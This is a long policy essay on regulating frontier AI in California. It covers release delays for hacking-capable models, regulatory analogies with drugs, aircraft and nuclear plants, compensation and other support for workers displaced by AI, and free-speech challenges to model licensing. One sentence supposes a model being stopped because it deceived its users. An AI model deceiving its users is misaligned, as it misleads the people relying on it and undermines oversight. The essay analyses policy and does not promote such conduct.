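Holding back one model achieves little if people can get an equivalent one elsewhere. Suppose a company plans to release a hacking model on 1 March and a rival will offer an equally capable one, with equally weak safeguards, on 1 April. A 180-day delay for the first company keeps the ability off the market for only 31 days. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, the same delay keeps it off the market for the full 180 days. A delay is most useful when a company is clearly ahead, or when the board can apply the same standard to its close rivals.

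Ramarao's measure had a serious weakness because it would have left Anthropic and Google free to launch similar models. Oldham's frontier measure would have covered them too, though the commission could not have delayed the whole industry at once.

Substitution matters less when the fault is specific to one model. If a board had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived its users, the decision would still have been useful even though other companies had equally capable models, because customers could have used one that reported its actions more honestly.

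Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control. Booz Allen reports that both American and Chinese models already have meaningful hacking abilities, and that the wider field is quickly catching up with the leaders. In June, Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the work that had led the government to restrict Fable 5. Withholding a model because of an ability that open models already have does little to hinder attackers and deprives defenders of a tool.

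Advocates can answer that a few months without an open copy are still valuable if defenders use the time to repair software. This is persuasive for hacking, where a repair can remove the danger permanently. It is less persuasive for helping to design a virus, where a few months may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

A model can also be stolen. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop organised cybercriminals or dishonest employees. Companies have improved their security since, but if a board delays a release without checking how well the company protects the model's weights, thieves may still be able to take them.

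Developers' broader objection is that restrictions at home help foreign competitors, especially in China. The strength of this objection depends on what the board restricts. If it delays a public release, the developer loses sales but can keep using the model for its own research, so the country's technical lead shrinks little. Delaying training does reduce the lead. A rule that covers internal use has an effect between these two, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones.

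Companies might also move their research from California to Texas or Washington state, where they could still serve Californian customers. Moving a laboratory is expensive, and employees may refuse to go, but a developer facing repeated six-month delays might move anyway. Companies could not avoid a federal rule by moving to another state. A California rule that covered every model sold to Californians would remove most of the benefit of moving, but it would raise harder legal questions about the state's authority.

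Moving abroad is harder because frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten large companies, and that many steps in making the chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide. He proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their domestic rules for frontier AI. A developer would then gain little by moving to a country without such rules. But the system would require agreement among the chip-making countries and, by Belfield's estimate, would take years or decades to build. It would also do little about models already available to download.

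A common rule could also help developers who would prefer to slow down. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. If a board makes every leading developer meet the same standard, each is likely to lose fewer customers by being cautious. This works only among companies the board can regulate, so a capable foreign developer outside its reach would weaken the effect.

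### Harm avoided and benefit lost

Even a delay that reduces risk deprives users of the model's benefits while they wait. Suppose a new hacking model would bring its users benefits worth $10 million a day, so a 90-day delay costs them $900 million. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $50 billion and that approval prevents 24% of such disasters, as in the earlier example. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it is above 7.5%, because 7.5% × 24% × $50 billion is $900 million.

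An equally effective 45-day delay would need a chance of only 3.75%. Letting vetted security firms use the model during the delay would also lower the figure, since they would gain some of the benefits early and could fix weaknesses before criminals found them. But the relevant chance is the average across all the models a board delays. If it delays nine harmless models for every dangerous one, the losses from delaying all ten count against the harm it prevents.

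Nobody knows the true values for AI. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear power have decades of results, and Mark and Scher use all three as models for AI approval.

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. The delay prevented great harm in the United States, partly because evidence of the defects arrived from those countries in the meantime.

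Delays in approving drugs have also led to deaths. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken away at most about 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Together, these studies suggest that paying for more reviewers is a better way to shorten reviews than rushing the existing ones.

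The comparison with drug approval fails on measurement, because the FDA can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, but nobody can run a trial in which half the world is exposed to a hacking model. A dangerous drug also mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it and do far more damage in the worst case. Philipson's figures compare faster with slower approval, so we can't infer from them whether introducing approval would benefit a field that has none.

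The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this arrangement. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, then made it much more powerful after the initial risk assessment. The FAA officials responsible did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. An AI board that relied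 on developers' own tests could also miss a late change, or find a danger and still hesitate to act.

However, US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification deserves some of the credit, along with pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every accident. Aircraft engineers also have a numerical standard that AI testers lack. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a part will break, whereas the risk from a model that can hack depends on people who are looking for ways around its safeguards. An AI board would be easier to staff than an aviation regulator because it would oversee only a handful of developers, and it might not need to delegate as much of its work.

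A US nuclear reactor has traditionally needed one permit before construction and another licence before operation, much as an AI model might need approval before training and again before release. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation in an accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. But the process is slow. The developer of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the first reactor entered commercial service in 2023.

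Delays in building nuclear plants can cause deaths, because other power stations burn coal or gas in the meantime. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. It is hard to say how many more lives a faster regulator would have saved, since most of the time at Vogtle was spent on construction after the plant had its licence.

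Delaying a new reactor often prolongs the use of a more dangerous source of power, but customers waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. A short delay therefore deprives them only of the improvement between the two models. That improvement may be very small for a chatbot that writes slightly better emails, but large for a model that can find a new treatment or a flaw in a hospital's computers. A board that counts only the harm it prevents will not distinguish between these cases.

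## What developers might owe to displaced workers

Oldham's frontier measure counted job losses among the five harms that developers had to address, so a company with a poor plan for displaced workers could have had a release delayed even if the model itself was safe. Governments already help people who lose their jobs, mostly with money from taxpayers and employers, but Oldham wanted AI developers to pay.

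### The argument for compensation

Oldham opened the measure with findings that amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Job losses from AI are an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. Workers lose income and taxpayers fund social services, while developers collect the benefits.
2. Whoever causes a harm should bear its cost.
3. Developers cause the job losses.

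He concluded that developers should pay, and compared the duty to environmental law, personal injury law and workers' compensation.

Job losses differ from pollution because an employer can gain more from replacing a worker than the worker loses. Suppose a factory saves $5,000 by dumping waste that does $20,000 of damage. Society as a whole is $15,000 poorer. Now suppose a publisher replaces a translator who earns $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs $5,000. The publisher saves $55,000 in the first year. The translator spends six months out of work and then takes a job paying $45,000 a year, so their income that year falls by $37,500. The translator is much worse off, but the publisher's gain exceeds the translator's loss by $17,500. Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches people through changes in prices and wages, and they don't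 normally consider it a reason to discourage the activity.

On the same figures, the publisher could compensate the translator in full and still come out ahead. Some of the cost also falls on outsiders. In 2025 a laid-off Californian could draw unemployment benefits of up to $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700. Employers fund these benefits through a payroll tax that rises when they lay off more people, but the tax applied only to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay and could not exceed $434 per worker a year. Other employers and taxpayers therefore cover part of the cost of a large layoff. *Inefficient Automation* (2022), by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, also shows that firms can automate too quickly when displaced workers struggle to borrow while they look for new work. So there is an externality, but it is smaller than workers' total losses.

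The principle that whoever causes a harm should pay for it is too broad. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees by more than half. The court awarded them nothing, and English and American law still generally does not compensate losses from fair competition. If developers must compensate customer service agents, it seems to follow that Netflix should have compensated the staff of video shops.

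Workers' compensation is a partial precedent for requiring developers to compensate displaced workers. Since the early twentieth century, American states have made employers pay for injuries at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some injuries are a predictable result of production, and it seems fairer to charge the business that profits than to leave the whole cost with the few people who get hurt. Advocates of compensating displaced workers can make the same argument about automation. But workers' compensation covers bodily injury, and workers gave up their right to sue in exchange for it, while displaced workers have no such right to give up.

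Advocates can also argue that AI differs from video streaming because it could take over many kinds of work at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move to. That would justify special treatment if true, but it is a prediction, and the evidence for it so far is limited.

The developer also makes layoffs possible without deciding whether they happen, since the employer makes that decision. Two insurance companies can buy the same AI system, and one may cut half its claims staff while the other keeps everyone and uses it to settle claims faster.

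Pollution law suggests why a government might charge the developer anyway. The United States collects fuel tax from distributors because there are far fewer of them than drivers. Coal mining is a closer comparison. A miner disabled by black lung disease claims first from the mining company responsible. If the miner worked for several companies, or for one that has since closed, a federal fund may pay instead, with money from a tax on each ton of coal. A developer that had to pay for lost jobs would raise its prices, so employers would bear part of the cost.

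The drawback is that customers who dismiss nobody, such as the insurer that kept all its staff, also pay the higher prices. Still, the comparison with coal is a better argument for a general charge on the AI industry than for a debt that one developer owes for particular lost jobs. Oldham's frontier measure relied on the idea of such a debt.

### The duty in each initiative

According to Ballotpedia, the first draft of the frontier measure would have required each company to plan how displaced workers and the public would benefit from AI. The amended version is narrower because it incorporates two limits from constitutional law, nexus and proportionality, which require an obligation to address a harm the company caused and to match the size of that harm. The commission could not have demanded money from a company merely because it was rich or because its technology was valuable.

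A company could have met the duty in any effective way, such as limiting what its system does, paying workers directly, contributing to a support fund or providing services like job placement. Oldham also let companies provide AI services instead of money if the services were "functionally equivalent" in reducing the harm.

This last option could have cost a company very little. Suppose a company offers 1,000 displaced accountants an AI tutor and values it at $10,000 each, the price of a comparable course with human teachers. The company would claim to have provided $10 million of help, although running the tutor might cost it a small fraction of that. Oldham's safeguard was to require measurable results, so the commission could have rejected the claim if few of the accountants found work.

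The measure would have given displaced workers no personal right to money. California residents could have sued over continuing violations, but only for a court declaration or an order to comply. Although the measure has "Worker Protection" in its title, Oldham included safety risks but not job losses in his list of core provisions, the parts he wanted to survive if a court struck down others.

Oldham's public benefit measure would have required companies to "assist workers displaced by AI", according to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Initiative 25-0033* (2026). The summary refers to AI in general, not just the company's own systems, so a small public benefit company might have had to help people who lost their jobs to a competitor's product. The summary gives no formula for how much help a company would have owed, and the Legislative Analyst's Office does not mention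 the duty in its review.

Ramarao based her measure on OpenAI's promises instead of harm, so nobody would have had to prove that the company's models caused a particular layoff. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Her board would have worked out what such commitments require in practice, and her definition of "Safety and Security" includes protection from "economic displacement without adequate mitigation" and a fair distribution of economic benefits.

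Anyone could have proposed a standard for the board to adopt. For example, a union might have suggested that OpenAI spend 1% of its revenue on retraining, while OpenAI suggested free online courses. The board would have needed five of its seven votes to adopt either proposal. OpenAI could not have defeated the union's proposal just by showing that it would reduce profits, but if the board had considered the two about equally good, it would have had to choose OpenAI's. Like the rest of Ramarao's measure, the duty would not have applied to Anthropic or Google.

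### Working out one company's bill

Before the commission could require a company to help displaced workers under the frontier measure, it would have needed substantial evidence for each of these findings:

- identifiable job losses in California have happened or are reasonably certain to happen;
- the losses are attributable to the adoption of the company's AI systems, or of systems with similar capability;
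- the company's contribution to them is not remote or speculative;
- the help required does not exceed the company's proportionate share of responsibility.

A simple formula shows how these limits would work:

bill = jobs lost × share due to AI × company's share of that × cost per worker

As an example with invented figures, suppose California's call centres cut 10,000 jobs. The commission finds that AI caused 40% of the losses, that one company is responsible for 30% of those, and that each lost job costs the worker $25,000. AI then accounts for 4,000 lost jobs and the company for 1,200 of them, so the company owes $30 million.

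The share due to AI is the hardest number to establish. If it changes and everything else stays the same, the results are:

| Share of losses due to AI | Jobs lost to AI | Company's part | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | $7.5 million |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,200 | $30 million |
| 70% | 7,000 | 2,100 | $52.5 million |

Experts could easily disagree about how many job losses AI caused. A call centre might close after losing a large customer, moving some work abroad and installing a chatbot in the same year. To work out AI's share, someone has to estimate how many people the centre would employ without the chatbot.

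The company's share is also uncertain. If it is between 15% and 45%, the bill could range from $3.75 million to almost $79 million. The commission might measure the share by revenue, number of users or the amount of work each company's models do, and each measure would favour different companies. Oldham included similar systems, which seems to spare the commission from proving which company's model replaced each worker.

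California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they could not identify who had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This worked because the pills were essentially identical, but AI models are used in different ways. Under the same rule, a company whose chatbot mostly helps students with essays might pay for call centre job losses it had little to do with.

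Having each developer pay a proportionate share would also leave some job losses uncovered. If open-weight models and foreign companies outside the measure caused a quarter of the job losses from AI, no developer would pay for that quarter.

Even the cost per worker is open to dispute. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the following decades. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000. At this cost, the middle bill in the example would rise from $30 million to about $101 million.

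Attribution is much easier when one product replaces one team. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In a similar case in California, the commission could have used its subpoena power to compare contracts, usage records and staff numbers. But employers rarely give such a clear account, and Klarna's was soon in doubt. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting human agents again.

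Oldham allowed for wrong predictions. The commission could have charged for future job losses only if it had substantial evidence of how employers would use the technology. If the projected losses had not appeared within three years, the company would have received a refund or a credit against later obligations. A company that paid $30 million in advance, for instance, would have recovered $15 million if only half the losses appeared. If losses exceeded the projection, the commission could have asked for more.

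Refunds could have hurt workers by delaying their payments. The measure's one fund could pay only for running the commission, and Oldham did not say who would hold advance payments. No one could have recovered money that workers had already spent on rent or courses, so guaranteeing refunds would have meant holding the money until the losses were certain, which would have been too late to help. Credits avoid this problem as long as the company still owes something.

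Companies could also have asked a court to decide whether an obligation was proportionate, without deferring to the commission. Each large bill could therefore have led to a dispute between economists, which the commission would have had to pay for out of a limited budget. The expense might have been worthwhile if economists could reliably separate AI's effect on employment from the effects of everything else.

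### What the employment data show

The most detailed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), finds a clear pattern in employment but cannot determine how much of it AI caused. It uses records from the payroll processor ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

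Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap, up from 15% a year earlier, came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

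The researchers used data on requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. The declines were concentrated in the first group. In the second, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

This pattern fits the idea that AI is replacing entry-level work, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology companies or allowed for rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT was released. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the method of calculation. The researchers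 call the results descriptive and do not offer a causal estimate.

Another reason not to read the 19% as jobs lost is that the gap can widen without anyone being out of work. If a graduate who cannot find office work trains as an electrician, employment falls in the exposed occupations and rises in the others.

In early 2026, Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 firms in France for the Banque de France, the central bank. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

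Statistics Canada is more sceptical. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. Another Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy explains at least part of the drop.

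Companies' explanations for their layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. An executive may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with falling sales, because investors like to hear about new technology. Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs* notes that critics have accused some companies of using AI as a scapegoat in this way. Another executive may keep quiet about AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

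The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Genre and Parpais report what firms expect, while the American and Canadian studies count employed people. Total employment can grow while opportunities for 23-year-olds shrink. ADP's data include few very small firms and run six months longer than Mehdi and Frenette's. The countries also differ in their economies and labour laws.

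The Bank of Canada found that people in highly exposed occupations had become more likely to be unemployed mainly because jobs were harder to find, not because more people were losing or leaving them. An Irish government report, quoted by Gizmodo, also found that adjustment had come mainly through hiring. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites similar results for young workers in the United States and Britain.

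This creates a serious problem for Oldham's duty, which covered workers "displaced by AI" and their lost income and benefits. A graduate who applies for 200 programming jobs and gets none has not lost a job, and nobody can identify which of those jobs would have existed without AI. The measure would therefore have done least for the people AI is most likely, on current evidence, to have hurt. The commission would also have struggled to justify 40%, or any other figure, as AI's share of job losses across an industry. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment.

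That could change quickly if employers adopt AI more widely. But a law that depends on precise attribution will be hard to apply as long as researchers disagree about whether the effect is large or small.

### Laws that require disclosure or human decisions

Other policies avoid some of these difficulties by placing duties on employers or sharing the cost more widely:

| Policy | Who mainly pays | Must someone show that AI caused the loss? | Can it help people never hired? |
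|---|---|---|---|
| Oldham's frontier measure | Developers | Yes, with a percentage | Probably not |
| Layoff reporting | Employers, for paperwork | Yes, but the employer decides | No |
| Tax on AI use or profits | AI companies and their customers | No | Yes, depending on how the government spends it |
| Wage insurance | Usually taxpayers | No | No |
| Retraining | Usually taxpayers | No | Yes |

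Layoff reporting is the least burdensome option. New York already required large employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 Governor Hochul announced that they would also have to disclose whether AI was involved (Fisher Phillips' *AI Under Watch* describes the plan). The state added a checkbox to its form, but nearly a year later Bloomberg reported that no company had ticked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers also had little to gain by ticking the box.

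California passed its own version in September 2026. Under SB 951, employers must include information about AI in the notices that state law already requires before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the rule applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement by replacing or automating jobs. An employer that thinks AI caused 30% of a layoff might therefore report nothing. The notices also don't cover people the employer decided not to hire. Even so, consistent reports of the clearest cases would be better evidence for a future compensation scheme than press releases.

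Newsom signed SB 951 with three other workplace laws. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must check the decision against other information. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and SB 951. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

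SB 947 revives part of SB 7, a bill Newsom vetoed that would have required human review before an algorithm could fire or discipline a worker. Before the new laws passed, Rocha (2026) argued in *California's AI employment laws look tough, but they leave workers exposed* that the state's protections were still too weak. SB 947 does not stop a manager who has reviewed the evidence from replacing a worker with AI.

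Other new laws protect particular jobs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes one that stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. These protections are much stronger than a right to compensation, and they don't require anyone to measure AI's share of anything. They are easier to justify for teachers, whose personal contact with students is part of the service, than for data entry clerks. A state that protected every job this way would give up the savings that could pay for helping people into new work.

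None of these laws makes an AI developer pay displaced workers. Newsom also signed an executive order in May 2026 to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Taxes on AI

A tax raises money from the industry without anyone having to determine which company caused which loss. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model could go to the government for redistribution. If a developer had $20 billion a year in such revenue, this would raise $600 million, enough to pay 24,000 displaced workers $25,000 each.

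But a tax on use would charge a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses at the same rate as a company that uses it to replace its call centre. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declines in employment mainly where AI does people's tasks for them, so such a tax would fall partly on uses that don't appear to reduce employment. A tax on profits would discourage useful applications less, but it would raise nothing from a developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres.

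Existing taxes may favour automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25% or more, compared with about 5% for software and equipment after a 2017 reform. An employer can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Narrowing that gap would reduce the tax incentive to cut jobs, and it would not single out AI.

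Economists who support a special tax on automation generally want a modest one. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a government should tax robots only while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the labour force. Younger people can choose other careers, so the reason for the tax disappears as those workers retire. This argument is less convincing for AI if it keeps taking over new kinds of work, because a student choosing a career today cannot know which ones will be safe.

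### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers find another job but at lower pay. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a limited time. The United States has offered it to some workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the drop in their wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 in the first year and the remaining $2,500 in the second.

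In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers concluded that the programme probably paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

An earlier Canadian trial was less encouraging. In the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found one in time by only about four percentage points. The American result is promising, but it comes from older workers who lost jobs to trade, and both programmes depended on other jobs being available.

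Wage insurance would suit a 52-year-old translator better than a new graduate, who has no previous wage to insure. Its main advantage over Oldham's duty is that it could cover everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. That would cost more, but the government would spend the money on workers rather than on disputes over how much AI contributed to each job loss.

### Retraining

Retraining has mixed results, though it is popular with politicians and companies. In the 2010s the US Department of Labor ran a randomised trial of its main programmes for adults and displaced workers at 28 sites. Individual help from employment staff, such as career advice and job search assistance, raised earnings. Adding an offer of funding for training had little or no further effect on earnings over the first 30 months.

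Since 1962, the US government had also offered training and extended income support, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, to groups of workers whose job losses it linked to foreign trade. An official evaluation published in 2012 compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less four years later, partly because they had spent so long in training. Hyman reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck, and he used this to estimate the programme's effect. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years.

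Hyman's method is more convincing because who got help depended largely on chance rather than on the workers' own circumstances. But he also found that the annual gains had faded by the end of the ten years. If every few years AI changes which skills employers want, a course that takes a long time to pay for itself is a much riskier investment.

Some training works considerably better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of programmes that train people for specific industries in cooperation with employers. Participants earned between 14% and 39% more in the year after training. These programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served people on low wages, so an experienced lawyer or programmer might gain less.

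Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows that a government can attribute job losses to a cause without calculating its exact share. Officials only had to decide whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to a group's layoffs. A similar rule for AI would need much less precise evidence than Oldham's formula, because a call centre's workers would qualify whether AI caused 30% or 70% of the job losses. Some claims would still be hard to decide, and the rule would not help people who were never hired. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it, so workers' access to it depended on continued political support.

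### What developers have proposed

Developers have supported helping displaced workers, but generally through public programmes or voluntary training. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it aimed to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and would build a platform to match workers with employers. The training may help people who can combine AI with skills they already have. It would also teach millions of people to use OpenAI's products, so the company would benefit even if few of them found better jobs.

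Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from outside researchers, without endorsing all of them, and grouped them by how badly AI might affect jobs. Training grants and tax incentives to keep and retrain staff could be useful in almost any case. If displacement became more serious, a government could tax computing power or AI output and create a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by AI. The ideas for the most extreme cases include a national investment fund that owns shares in AI companies. Matching the response to the damage is sensible, but someone must measure the damage and decide when to move to stronger measures, and by then many workers may already have gone years without suitable work.

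In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed giving the public a stake in large companies. Each year, companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund that would pay every adult. Landowners would pay a similar tax. A company worth $500 billion would contribute $12.5 billion in shares a year, far more than any bill in the call centre example.

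Altman also helped to fund a trial of regular cash payments. Researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Results published in 2024 showed that the group receiving $1,000 worked a modest 1.3 or so fewer hours a week on average. The trial took place in an economy with plenty of jobs, so it did not test payments as a replacement for wages after AI has taken over much of the work.

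A public fund would not require proof of causation, and it could help graduates who never found a first job. It would also pay out more if AI made companies much more valuable. But every adult would receive the same amount, so a translator who lost a $60,000 salary would get no more than a neighbour whose job was safe. A government would still need wage insurance or something like it to replace more of the translator's lost income.

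## Whether such rules would survive in court

Any rule that let officials hold back a frontier model would face lawsuits, probably before officials had used it. No court has ruled on the three California initiatives, because none became law, but the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the effects of Oldham's frontier measure would depend partly on how much of it survived under state and federal law. A company that sues usually starts by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. To get one, it normally has to show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

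Mark and Scher argue in detail that licensing can be constitutional. They expect pre-release approval to survive a free speech challenge and see slow administrative procedure as the largest obstacle. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so some optimism about the law is to be expected. But the two advise legislators to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly, which is sensible because a law drafted to withstand strong protection will also survive if courts grant less.

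### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards, such as requiring a licence to print a newspaper. A developer would argue that a model is expression, so requiring approval before release is like requiring a licence to speak.

The best-known precedent for a developer challenging such rules is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules classed such software as a weapon and required a licence. A federal district court decided that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed. It objected that officials had almost unlimited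 discretion, no firm deadline and little court supervision. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* binds no court today, though its reasoning is still influential.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. The distinction is reasonable but less secure than they suggest. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to the machine-readable version of a program, but the panel left that question open.

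Rules about a model's answers raise a separate First Amendment problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. It said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression. A developer could argue that training a model to answer in a certain way is expression too. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally covers what models write, partly because readers have a right to receive it. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that no person intends to say what a model produces. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, suggested that the link to a human speaker may weaken when AI makes the choices. In 2025, a Florida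 judge hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined, at that early stage, to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

The best defense of an approval rule is that it controls what a model does, not what anyone says. Courts have often accepted this reasoning about software. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it considered the code speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress's concern about foreign access to users' data was unrelated to what users said. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network similarly concerns what the model does.

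A rule that does not depend on a message's content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. A rule that singles out a subject usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, which it often fails to do. Safety tests are hard to place in either category because most of them examine text. A requirement to block instructions for making a virus, for example, singles out a subject.

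Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics could raise two objections: that a language model's function is to express things, so nobody can regulate its function without regulating expression, and that safety training can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, including politics. They reply that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to listed terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was near. *Holder* supports their argument about the government's interest, but the comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help given in coordination with particular groups, while a developer releases a model to everyone.

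If a court did treat approval as a licence to speak, the procedure would matter. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, is the main source of the required safeguards. The table applies Mark and Scher's version of them to the two California measures with the fullest procedures:

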